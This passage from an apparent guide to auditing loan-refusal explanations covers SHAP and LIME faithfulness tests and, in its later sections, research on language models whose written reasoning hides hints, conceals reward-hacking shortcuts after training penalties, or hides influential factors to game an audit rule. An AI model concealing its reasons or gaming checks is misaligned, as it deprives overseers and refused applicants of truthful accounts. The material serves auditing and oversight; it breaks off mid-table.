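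The attribution correctly describes the arithmetic, because raising the tax figure alone would raise the result, but it is wrong as advice and doesn't show who repays loans. Haufe and colleagues list LIME and counterfactuals among the other methods with this problem. Their finding also complicates the expert review of attributions proposed in the EU's draft rules for medicine makers. The expert could reject a good model because it used a tax bill, or suspect discrimination because it used age, when the model was only using that input to correct another.

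### When the two sides want different things

Bordt and colleagues object to post-hoc explanations on different grounds. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as a developer looking for faults in a model, from adversarial ones, where the explanation's provider and recipient have opposing interests. A loan refusal is adversarial because the applicant may want to contest the decision and the lender would prefer that they didn't.

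The argument starts from the purpose of explanations, which are meant to help people decide whether to trust a system, challenge a decision or do better next time. All of these uses require the explanation to be true. But a complicated model's decision can be summarized in several defensible ways, none of which is the single true reason. The lender chooses the explanation method, its settings, the comparison group and the model itself, and two models that agree on a decision can produce different explanations of it. The lender can therefore pick an explanation that suits it without writing anything false. If 100 counterfactuals are valid, it can send the one about income and withhold the one that might prompt a discrimination claim. Researchers have also shown that a dishonest provider can manipulate explanations.

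Bordt and colleagues argue that an auditor can check an explanation only by querying the model, and that an auditor with that access no longer needs the explanation. They advise auditors to ignore the company's explanations and test the model directly for whatever they are worried about, such as unequal approval rates.

This is a strong argument against accepting the lender's SHAP charts as evidence that its model is fair, but a weaker one against auditing refusal letters. The applicant can't query the model, and the law may entitle them to reasons, so somebody has to check the reasons they get. Even if a refusal has no single true reason, a stated reason can still be false. For example, the claim that "one missed payment instead of two would have led to approval" is either true of the model or not. Selective omissions are harder to catch than false reasons, so the lender's third criterion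 also forbids leaving out an input that had a larger effect than one the letter names.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) reached a similar view in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025), a January white paper for experts, including those working out how to apply the AI Act. The paper accepts that post-hoc methods are useful for research and for improving models, but concludes that their limitations make secure and reliable use in assessments and consumer protection "questionable". The problems it discusses include disagreement between methods and openness to manipulation, according to a trade association's summary, Silicon Saxony's *BSI* (2025).

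Auditors can still use attributions despite the word "questionable". It is sensible to treat an attribution supplied by the lender like an engineer's statement, as a lead to investigate rather than a finding.

### Fixing the settings in advance

One reply to these criticisms is that the lender should commit to its settings before it explains anything. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that an attribution has meaning only together with the assumptions behind it. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. For this lender, a short version might be:

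| Setting | What the lender could commit to |
|---|---|
| Result explained | The score, not the approval or refusal |
| Missing inputs | Independent filling |
| Comparison group | Last year's applicants who scored 600 to 620, in a file with a recorded hash |
| Overlapping inputs | Salary and overtime pay count as one input |
| Calculation | The exact method for trees, with the software version recorded |
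| Reasons in the letter | Every input that lowered the score by at least five points |

With these settings on record, the auditor can recompute any letter, and the lender can't switch methods when an applicant looks likely to sue. The lender can also use the letter to tell applicants whom it compared them with.

An explanation can be wrong even when its settings are fixed. A lender could try several comparison groups, choose the one that keeps awkward inputs out of its letters, and then apply it consistently. The auditor should ask who chose each setting, what alternatives they considered, and whether they had seen the results before choosing.

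### Models that people can read directly

Another reply is to stop using models that need post-hoc explanations. Günther and colleagues cite Rudin (2019) as the best-known call to do this. Even Lundberg and Lee accept that a simple model is its own best explanation. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes directly readable models as complete explanations of themselves, provided they are small enough for people to understand.

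Suppose the lender used a scorecard that looked up points for each input separately and added them, which statisticians call a generalised additive model. In the earlier example of points under the US rules, the refused applicant received 20 fewer points for payment history than the average for people near the cut-off. Anyone with the scorecard could check this on paper. SHAP with independent filling and the same comparison group would also give −20, because for additive models it subtracts the group's average points for each input from the applicant's points.

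The lender might instead offer a surrogate, a small decision tree fitted to imitate its real model. This is still a post-hoc explanation. If the surrogate matched the real model on 95% of the 40,000 decisions, it would be wrong about 2,000 of them, and the March refusal could be one.

Even a readable model can be misunderstood. Anyone reading the formula 10 × *x*₁ can see that the model doesn't use postcodes, but not that everyone with the worse score lives in the same ones. The formula that adds a tax bill to a bank balance is also easy to read but easy to misunderstand. Haufe and colleagues warn that nobody can interpret even simple models properly without knowing how the inputs are related in the training data. Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this where the two sides have opposed interests.

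The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think that complex models can perform better, though they also cite doubts, raised in a report involving Canada's financial supervisor, about whether they always do. They suggest making developers justify a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones under a range of conditions. The lender could do this by training a scorecard on the same loans and testing both models on later loans that were not used to train either. If the scorecard did equally well, the trees would be hard to defend. If it wrongly refused hundreds more reliable borrowers a year, those borrowers would lose loans so that everyone else could get clearer letters.

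### Accepting less explanation, with safeguards

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let financial firms use some complex models that fall slightly short of the normal standard for explainability, provided the models perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones and are not too risky for their purpose. The firm would have to accept extra safeguards, which could include closer monitoring, better data controls, more human oversight and frequent tests of whether the model's outputs stay stable, some of them run by outsiders. Automatic "circuit breakers" would stop the model in extreme conditions. If a fault could seriously harm customers or the firm, the firm would have to be ready to withdraw the model quickly. For models that help to set a bank's minimum capital, supervisors could limit the types of lending covered or set a minimum for the results.

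An auditor could check most of these safeguards more easily than an explanation. For example, a drill would show whether the circuit breaker stops the model. However, the proposal doesn't quantify "significantly better", so the lender and its supervisor would have to agree on a number before comparing the models.

The safeguards also protect the bank and its customers as a group more than they help any one applicant. The person refused in March could not learn the reason from stable outputs and a working circuit breaker. In the United States, even if a supervisor accepted a complex model, Regulation B would require the lender to give that person specific and accurate reasons, so the auditor would still have to check the reasons in the letter against the model.

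## Testing an explanation against the model

The lender took the reasons in its refusal letters from SHAP. To find out whether those reasons are right, the auditor has to run the model, starting with the tests that take the least work.

### Recomputing the explanation

The auditor draws 100 refusal letters at random, retrieves the input values, model file and explanation settings behind each one, and runs the explanation software again. The auditor then counts how many letters have the same reasons in the same order. Because this lender uses the exact method for trees, the shares should match apart from rounding. A mismatch usually means someone changed the comparison group or updated the software.

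The lender needs to have kept the original shares, not just the reasons it printed. Fresz and colleagues suggest that the law may require firms to save explanations in a form others can examine later, along with the interpretation made by whoever relied on them.

A perfect match shows only that the lender followed its own procedure. Checking that the shares add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the average proves even less. Sarpong and Commey list this check among the measures of faithfulness in use, but point out that methods whose shares add up by design pass it trivially. If a bug swapped debt's share with the share for missed payments, the total would still be right.

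### A deletion test on 100 refused loans

In a deletion test, the auditor removes the inputs identified as important in an explanation and checks whether the output changes more than when other inputs are removed. The auditor removes an input by replacing its value with the average for applicants just above the cut-off, as in the lender's third criterion.

Suppose the model has 20 inputs and each of the 100 letters names two. The auditor replaces those two, runs the model, restores them, and then does the same with other pairs:

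| Inputs replaced | Average rise in score | Refusals that became approvals |
|---|---|---|
| The two in the letter | 26 points | 41 of 100 |
| The two most closely correlated with them | 12 points | 18 of 100 |
| Two others chosen at random | 4 points | 9 of 100 |

Five refused loans became approvals in both the first and last tests, 36 did so only with the letter's inputs, and four only with the random ones. If the letters' inputs worked no better than random ones, a split this favourable to the letters would occur less than once in ten million samples. The 59 refusals that stayed refusals aren't evidence against the letters, because some applicants are so far below the cut-off that changing any two inputs would still leave them refused.

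These averages can hide bad letters. Twenty inputs make 190 pairs, so the auditor can test every pair on each of the 100 loans in 19,000 runs and see where the pair named in each letter ranks. An arbitrary pair would rank in the top 19 about one time in ten. Suppose the pairs in 88 letters rank that high. The auditor would then investigate the other 12.

The reverse test keeps the letter's inputs and replaces the other 18. If the score stays below the cut-off, the named inputs were enough for a refusal. This test helps when missed payments and debt would each have led to a refusal on its own. Sarpong and Commey call the two tests "comprehensiveness" and "sufficiency".

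### Applicants who could not exist

Some of the 12 suspicious letters may be accurate. Suppose the model uses both the number of missed payments in the past year and the number of months since the last one. An applicant missed two payments, the latest three months ago, and the letter gives missed payments as the reason. The auditor sets the number of missed payments to zero but leaves the other input at three months, which creates an applicant who missed nothing all year but missed a payment three months ago. Many of the model's trees still lower the score because of the recent missed payment, so the score rises by only two points and the letter appears to be wrong. When the auditor changes both inputs, the score rises by 31 points, which is consistent with the letter.

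Impossible applicants can also make a bad explanation look good. The training data contained no such applicants, so the model's score for them may jump for reasons unrelated to the input's importance. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) credits a method called ROAR with exposing this problem. ROAR removes the inputs from the data, retrains the model and measures how much worse it performs.

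However, retraining tests a new model, which may rely on different information from the original. A model retrained without the number of missed payments can recover much of the same information from the date, so its accuracy may hardly fall even if the original model relied on the number. The new model can also learn from the pattern of removals. If the software blanks missed payments mainly for people who defaulted, the model can use the blanks to predict default. A later method, ROAD, fills the gaps with estimated values instead of retraining.

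For this lender, a simpler remedy is to list the inputs that can't change independently and replace them as a group. The auditor should write the list before testing, since otherwise they could keep regrouping inputs until every letter passed. If nine of the 12 letters now pass with the grouped inputs, the other three probably give a wrong reason.

Even a sound deletion test provides evidence only about the model. In the earlier example, a model used the size of a tax bill to correct a bank balance, although the bill had no link to repayment. Haufe and colleagues show that removing such an input makes predictions worse, so an explanation that ranks it as important counts as faithful.

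### FinRegLab's test of credit explanations

Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, ran the largest experiment on refusal reasons among the studies discussed here. Working with FinRegLab, a US research nonprofit, they used real credit bureau data from 2009 to 2017. They took 3,000 applicants whom a tree-based model had given more than a 10% chance of default and treated them as refused. Tools from five companies and four open-source tools each had to identify four inputs behind every refusal, for models ranging from a logistic regression (a simple weighted formula) to a neural network with hundreds of inputs.

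Nobody knew the true reasons, so Blattner and Spiess used two indirect tests. One was a deletion test that moved the four inputs in the applicant's favour. The other avoided invented people by looking for a real applicant who closely matched the refused one on those four inputs. If the model would have approved the match, something outside the four must have mattered. For the two complex models, the averages were:

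| How the tool chose its four inputs | Matching applicants approved | Refused applicants approved after the change |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest shares against the applicant | 4% | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 2% |

Two other SHAP tools ranked inputs by the size of their shares regardless of direction, so their reasons could include an input that had helped the applicant. They did worse than the SHAP tools in the table, and up to 24% of their matches would have been approved. So the auditor should ask how the lender turns the shares into reasons.

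The results also depended on the model. On the logistic regression, changing the inputs LIME picked cut the predicted chance of default by an average of 12 percentage points, compared with 7 for the better SHAP tools. The lender can't cite this study as proof that its own letters are right, particularly because the study tested the inputs the tools picked, not the wording applicants would read.

Later work found that deletion results depend heavily on the replacement value. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites a comparison in which changing that value changed the ranking of six attribution methods. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) therefore scored its methods with two kinds of replacement, and it would be sensible for an auditor to use at least two as well.

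A good result can hold up when other settings change. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) masked parts of 30 sales histories, from most to least important, and compared the effect on the forecast with that of masking in random order. It repeated the test with five random draws of background data. The gap between the two orders stayed between 0.216 and 0.263. In every run, chance alone would have produced a gap that large less than one time in a thousand.

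### Small changes and new random seeds

An applicant who earns €50 more should get much the same explanation if the score barely changes. To test this, the auditor makes small changes to each of the 100 applications, keeps the versions whose scores barely move, and counts how often the main reason stays the same. The auditor needs to leave out versions whose scores jump, because their explanations should change too. For example, if a tree splits at €30,000, a €50 raise can change the decision.

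The auditor also reruns the software on identical data with new random seeds, because many tools estimate their shares from random samples. The exact method for trees doesn't, so it would pass automatically. Suppose the true shares are −18 for missed payments and −17 for debt, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3. The difference between the estimates then has a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2, so debt ranks first in about 41% of runs. Using a hundred times as many samples would cut the standard deviation of each error to 0.3 and the proportion of runs that rank debt first to about 1%.

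Stability is easy to achieve dishonestly. A lender that told everyone "your income is too low" would get a perfect score.

### When explanation methods disagree

The auditor can also run a second explanation method and count how many reasons the two share. Suppose SHAP's top four are missed payments, debt, income and account age, and LIME's are debt, missed payments, rent and recent credit applications. They share two of four, so their agreement is 0.5. A measure that also requires the same rank gives zero, because neither shared reason has the same position in both lists. Stricter measures check whether a shared input counted against the applicant under both methods.

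In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists and then developed six measures of how closely two explanations agree. Of those interviewed, 21 had often seen explanation methods disagree. One recalled two explanations that differed on whether bankruptcy counted for or against refusing a loan.

They then compared six methods on four datasets, including 1,000 German loan applicants. They used enough random samples for the explanations to stabilize, so sampling noise can't account for much of the disagreement. For a neural network trained on data from COMPAS, a system that predicts reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German loans, which have 20 inputs instead of seven. The simplest measure, the share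 of inputs that two lists have in common, can also overstate agreement. Two lists of five inputs chosen from seven must share at least three, so the measure can't fall below 0.6.

Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. When people saw a disagreement involving SHAP, they chose SHAP 66.7% of the time. Their reasons for choosing a method included its theory, its publication date, and how well its explanation matched their intuition. When asked about their daily work, 86% of responses described either personal rules of thumb or no way to resolve such conflicts. This percentage is based on only 14 people, and only two of them mentioned measuring faithfulness.

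Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. In Blattner and Spiess's study, pairs of the best SHAP tools shared on average only 1.8 of four reasons on the complex models, partly because many inputs carried similar information. Grouping the inputs into broader categories, such as loan balance or severe delinquency, raised the overlap to about 2.3.

Two methods may also measure different things. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that measures how much knowing an input helps someone predict the model's output. For one 30-year-old patient, this method indicated that age lowered a model's estimate of diabetes risk, while SHAP indicated that age raised it.

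Agreement doesn't prove faithfulness either, since two methods can share a mistake. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that explanation methods agree more often. A lender that trained its model this way might do well on an agreement test without giving more accurate reasons. The auditor should use disagreement to decide which letters to examine further, and use the deletion test to judge whether the reasons in them are faithful.

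### Randomising the model

If someone scrambles what a model has learned, its explanations should change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on heat maps for image models. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer starting at the output, and compared each new map with the original. They also trained a new network on images with shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

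Gradients and GradCAM passed the test. The maps from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM hardly changed when the model's weights were randomised. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained model. People could easily miss this failure, because an outline of a bird looks like a good explanation for the answer "bird". With two other methods, the bird was still visible after the correlation between the old and new maps, calculated with the signs of their values kept, had fallen to about zero.

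Whether Guided BackProp passes depends on how the test is set up. It passed in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), which used images with more than one object and trained models to recognise different ones. Researchers still use the original approach. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image model, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* ran a variant on 100 images instead of its full 1,000 to limit computation.

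The lender's trees have no weights to randomise, but the auditor can shuffle the outcomes among the training loans, retrain the model and generate explanations for the same 100 applications. If the letters hardly change, the lender may be choosing reasons with a fixed rule, such as citing missed payments whenever an applicant has any. This test detects explanations that don't depend on the model, but not ones that misrepresent it in other ways, such as by reversing the sign of every share.

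### Models with a known answer

The auditor can write a formula whose correct explanation is obvious and check whether the lender's software produces it. The formula might start at 700 and subtract 30 points for each missed payment and 2 points for every €1,000 of debt. The auditor runs the formula on real applicants' data, so that the inputs are related in the usual ways, and compares the software's shares with the correct ones. With the lender's settings, the other 18 inputs should all get zero.

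Explaining the formula itself is better than explaining a model trained on its results. A trained model might use the date of the last missed payment instead of the number of missed payments, and the auditor would no longer know which explanation is correct.

Haufe and colleagues favour such tests because real data comes without correct explanations to compare against. But the tests still need a definition of "correct". Rawal and colleagues built one case in which an input carried no information about a model's output and another in which an input was informative. Only their own method gave the correct result for both inputs, while SHAP and LIME did not. They define importance as predictive value, which is what their method measures. For the lender's third criterion, a correct explanation would instead give the effect of changing the input.

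Passing is necessary but not sufficient, because software that handles a two-part formula may still fail on hundreds of trees.

### Setting the pass mark

No standard sets a limit on how many wrong reasons are acceptable. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that no measure of an explanation's correctness or completeness is universally accepted, and Fresz and colleagues add that different ways of evaluating explanations can contradict each other. US regulators have also left the question open. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stressed that lenders should validate the tools they use to explain complex models, but according to FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), the Bureau did not discuss validation methods or accuracy thresholds.

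An explanation needs to do more than perform better than random. In Blattner and Spiess's study, most of the LIME results for the complex models beat random inputs in the matching test, but on average the model would still have approved more than a quarter of the matching applicants.

The auditor and lender should therefore set the pass marks in the audit plan and base them on the harm a wrong reason could cause. An applicant who is wrongly told that debt was the reason may spend a year paying it off and be refused again. If the real reason was a missed payment that the credit bureau recorded by mistake, the applicant also loses the chance to correct it. The lender refused 15,400 people last year, so even a 2% error rate would mean 308 letters with a wrong reason.

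With three wrong letters in a random sample of 100, the true rate could be as high as 7.6% at 95% confidence, or nearly 1,200 people. That result would pass a limit of 10% but fail a limit of 2%. A sample of 100 is too small to meet the 2% limit even with no wrong letters, because it would show only that the rate is under 3%. Meeting the 2% limit requires a sample of at least 149 letters with none wrong.

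For this lender, the plan might say:

| Test | Possible pass mark | Reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputing | Every letter gives the same reasons | The lender controls all the settings |
| Deletion | At 95% confidence, no more than 2% of letters give a wrong reason | Applicants may spend money and time acting on a reason |
| Small changes and new seeds | The main reason stays the same in 95% of reruns | The reason shouldn't depend on luck |
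| Agreement between methods | None | Both methods may be right, or both wrong |
| Shuffled outcomes | Average correlation with the original shares below 0.2 | A higher figure suggests that the reasons ignore the model |
| Known answer | Inputs that the formula ignores get zero | Anything else is a fault in the software or its settings |

### Whether people understand the reason and can act on it

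A letter could pass all of these tests even if nobody understands it. To test understanding, the auditor could recruit 200 people similar to the lender's applicants and give half of them a refusal letter with reasons and the other half one without. Each person then sees two altered versions of the refused application and picks the one they think the model would approve. If 71 of the 100 people given reasons choose correctly, compared with 54 of the others, the reasons probably helped. Asking people whether the letter was clear would be cheaper, but they may think they understand a letter that has misled them.

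Loan officers need a different test, because their job includes catching the model's mistakes. The auditor can include some wrong recommendations in a set of practice cases and compare how many the officers catch with and without explanations. Explanations may not help them catch more. Krishna and colleagues cite a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which supposedly interpretable models could make people worse at noticing and correcting errors. They also cite Kaur and colleagues, who found that even data scientists did not understand explanation tools well or use them effectively to find faults in models. Neither result shows how well this lender's applicants or officers would use explanations.

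An explanation that people approve of still has to be tested against the model. Rawal and colleagues compared explanations of a model's predictions about court appeals with the passages that human annotators had marked as important. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, their method scored 0.77, SHAP 0.74 and random highlighting 0.47. These scores measure how well an explanation matches a person's reading of the case, but the model may have relied on other passages. Haufe and colleagues warn that experts can hold mistaken beliefs and may adjust their judgement to fit wrong explanations they have seen before.

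A separate test is whether applicants could act on the reasons they are given. Blattner and Spiess asked companies to find changes, ideally no more than four per person, that would get each refused applicant approved within a year. They checked the answers by computer, without involving any applicants. For the logistic regression, the proposed changes led to approval for 80% of applicants on average. For the tree-based model, the average was 36%. The best tool for that model reached 98% but proposed an average of 235 changes per person. About a quarter of the changes proposed for the tree-based model were larger than any seen in the data over a year.

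A letter explaining a credit score can be easy to understand and still be wrong. "You missed two payments" is clear, but it misleads the applicant if setting the missed payments to zero adds one point and reducing the debt adds 40. Even an accurate explanation can be useless to the applicant. "Your oldest account is 14 months old" may be exactly what lowered the score, but the applicant can only wait for the account to age.

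An accurate reason can even harm the borrower. FinRegLab describes a model that treats late mortgage payments as a much worse sign when the mortgage is large. A letter that mentions both the late payments and the balance would accurately describe the model, but a borrower might respond by paying down the mortgage and then fall behind on other loans.

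## Reasons given by language models

The lender's language model, which reads bank statements and recommends approval or refusal, can write reasons for its recommendations. Applicants and loan officers will find these much easier to follow than a list of SHAP shares. The auditor still has to find out whether the stated reasons match what produced the recommendation.

### Before the answer and after it

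If a loan officer asks the model why it recommended refusal, the model writes a new text based on the bank statements, the recommendation and the question. That text does not have to match whatever led to the recommendation. A different model, given the same statements and told that the answer was "refuse", could write an equally convincing reason.

Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem in text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each new word depends partly on the words before it, so the reasoning can affect the answer, which makes it better evidence than a reason written afterwards. But *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from prompt to answer, one through the written reasoning and a shortcut around it. The lender's model might add up an applicant's rent and debts and refuse because of the total, or it might write the same sums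 while the applicant's surname leads to the refusal through the shortcut.

Even reasoning that a model writes before its answer can be a justification for an answer it had already reached. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) calls this post-hoc reasoning and distinguishes it from reasoning chains whose steps look coherent but have no causal link to the question or the answer.

Contradictory answers can expose unfaithful reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) separately asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models argued for yes both times. The rate reached 13% for one production model but was 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on. The lender's auditor could ask whether one applicant is a safer borrower than another, ask again with the names swapped, and check whether the model's reasoning defends contradictory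 answers.

### Planting a hint

The basic experiment on written reasoning has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that such hints changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied the test to reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the model's answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

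Young then tested 12 models that anyone can download, on 498 questions. Written hints switched the answer 10,276 times, in about a third of the runs. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Bigger models weren't consistently better, but the kind of hint made a large difference:

| What the hint gave as its source | Acknowledged in the reasoning |
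|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% |
| An expert's opinion | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% |

The two least acknowledged kinds are also the most likely to appear in a loan file, as earlier decisions and staff opinions.

Models also tend to acknowledge a hint in their reasoning but not in their final answer. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. If the lender's log keeps only the final answer, the auditor will miss most of these acknowledgments. The log should therefore keep the full reasoning, especially since a rerun may produce different text.

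DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, against 39% the year before, but this doesn't show that the model improved. Young's hints were more explicit, and the model version and counting method may also have differed. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three counting methods to the same cases and got 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under one method and seventh under another, partly because some methods count any mention of the hint, while others require the reasoning to rely on it. The auditor should choose a definition of faithfulness before running the test.

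The test also needs a control for chance. Suppose the auditor takes 200 applications that the lender's model approved and adds a note to each in which a branch manager advises refusal. The model now refuses 60 of them. When the auditor reruns the original 200 without the note, the model refuses 12. The note then probably explains only about 48 of the 60 refusals, and the model's reasoning for the rest may be accurate without mentioning it. Young ran each question without a hint only once, so some of the switches in that study may also have been due to chance.

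Even a worthless hint can influence a model's answer. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) attributed hints to a professor, a friend or a dog. In three families of open models, a hint added a roughly constant amount to the log-odds of the hinted answer, which is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for an answer with probability *p*. Adding 2, for example, would raise a probability of 10% to 45%, and one of 50% to 88%. The shift persisted when the prompt warned that the source was unreliable. The lender would therefore be safer keeping managers' notes out of the file than telling the model to ignore them.

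Neither Young nor Guo and colleagues tested the strongest models now on sale. A lender that uses one would have to run the experiment itself.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. In October 2026, Google reported that this had happened in a small run that was not part of any production model (Dragan and Popa, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Google had meant to penalise shortcuts, which are ways of earning a high score without doing the task as intended, but it accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well.

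Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that explicit mentions of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall.

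If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Someone who only searched the reasoning for mentions of shortcuts would have reported a big improvement even though silent shortcuts had roughly quadrupled.

Google gave the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. An auditor should ask the vendor whether any reward or penalty depended on the reasoning, and ask the lender the same about its own fine-tuning. A lender that penalised every mention of nationality might get a model that still uses nationality without mentioning it.

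### When the answer depends on the reasoning

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) that hint experiments make written reasoning look worse than it is. No short text can list everything that influenced a model, so a missing hint may mean the reasoning is incomplete rather than false. They took cases that the hint test had called unfaithful and replaced the reasoning with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the reasoning had contributed to them even though it didn't mention the hint.

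They also sampled each answer many times. When the hint came from a professor, one small model had nearly a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. The other two models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts hardly helped when the hint was in metadata or visual marks. These results are not very reassuring for an audit. An applicant refused because of a surname is no better off if the reasoning was merely incomplete, and the log holds only one attempt per applicant. If every attempt had the same chance of mentioning the hint, a 90% chance over 16 attempts would require only about a 13% chance on each.

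Auditors have more reason to rely on written reasoning when the model can't do the task without it. If the lender's model can't total three months of transactions in one step, it has to write down intermediate totals, and the auditor can check them against the statements. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, adds that models struggle to control what they write in their reasoning. That should make it harder for a model to leave out a necessary but incriminating step.

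The auditor can test how much the lender's model relies on its reasoning by turning the reasoning off for 200 applications. If 190 recommendations stay the same, the reasoning is weak evidence of what determined them. If only 120 stay the same, the reasoning probably affects the recommendations, although the surname could also affect them. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be consistent with themselves, describes the more specific test of changing the factors cited as decisive in the reasoning and checking whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

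This kind of evidence may get weaker. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studied how well models can control their written reasoning and how well they perform without it. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control, while better base models and some architecture changes improved performance without reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. The auditor should therefore repeat the tests for each new model version.

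### Checks that reward leaving things out

An auditor could have the model rate how much each factor mattered, rather than explain itself in free text, and then check the ratings by changing the factors. Each check takes several queries, so the auditor may have to choose which factors to check. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the obvious way of choosing rewards a model for hiding factors.

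In their set-up, the model answers a question and gives each factor a rating *p* between 0 and 1. The factor's true influence, Δ, is the probability that replacing it changes the answer. The auditor estimates Δ by trying *n* replacements, usually three, and the model's penalty is the squared difference between its rating and the estimate. For a factor that the auditor checks, the expected penalty is

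(*p* − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/*n*

The first part is the error in the rating. The second is noise from using so few replacements, which is present even when the rating is honest. If the choice of checks doesn't depend on the ratings, the honest rating, *p* = Δ, gives the lowest expected penalty.

An auditor who can run only a few checks might concentrate them on the factors that the model rated highly. The model would then score best by rating every factor zero, because a factor rated zero is never checked or penalized, while an accurate rating above zero can be penalized because the checks are noisy. Rewarding the model for each reported factor that the auditor checks creates the opposite problem, because the model can then raise its score by reporting that irrelevant factors mattered.

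Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to reserve a share α of the checks for factors chosen without regard to the ratings. With *k* checks for *m* factors, the chance of checking a factor becomes

α × *k*/*m* + (1 − α) × *k* × *p*/(sum of all ratings)

They first tested the rules on a simulated agent that always minimises its expected penalty, using 4,000 records of real models answering questions. When the ratings determined the checks, the agent hid 36.9% of all factors by rating them zero and rated the other 63.1% truthfully. With the bonus, it exaggerated 63.1% of factors. The matching figures suggest that 63.1% of the factors had no influence, in which case the agent had hidden every factor that mattered. With fully independent checks, all its ratings were truthful. When 10% of the checks were reserved as independent, about 98% of ratings were truthful, with no increase in the total number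 of checks. Two other scoring formulas gave the same result.

The records came from five models, three from the Qwen family and two from DeepSeek, each answering 200 questions from each of four benchmarks. When simply asked for honest ratings, the models' accuracy varied widely. The score is 1 minus the average squared error, so 1 is perfect:

| Benchmark | Task | Factors rated | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
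| GSM8K | Maths word problems | Numbers in the problem | 0.965 |
| HotpotQA | Questions that combine several texts | Paragraphs | 0.783 |
| BBQ | Questions that probe social bias | Identity, behaviour and other details | 0.709 |
| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no questions that need background facts | Facts supplied as evidence | 0.458 |

On BBQ, models often under-reported the influence of identity. But some apparent errors may come from the test itself. In one HotpotQA case, a model answered "Not provided in the text" and rated one paragraph as important, yet removing any of the ten paragraphs changed its answer. The test required an exact match, so a slight rewording would have counted as a change.

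Zhang and colleagues also let the real models choose among possible sets of ratings. When the expected reward was printed beside each option, the models overwhelmingly hid factors if the ratings determined the checks, and overwhelmingly chose honesty if they didn't. They responded much more weakly when given only a description of the rule. This suggests that current models don't reliably work out for themselves when hiding factors would raise their reward, though a vendor that trained a model to score well in such audits could accidentally teach it to hide them.

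For the lender, suppose the auditor can check two of five factors per application. Replacing the missed payments or the debt always changes the recommendation, replacing the postcode changes it half the time, and replacing income or account age never does. If the model rates everything else honestly, its expected penalties for an honest postcode rating of 0.5 and for a false rating of zero are:

| Checks chosen independently of the ratings | Replacements per check | Penalty if honest | Penalty if it hides the postcode |
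|---|---|---|---|
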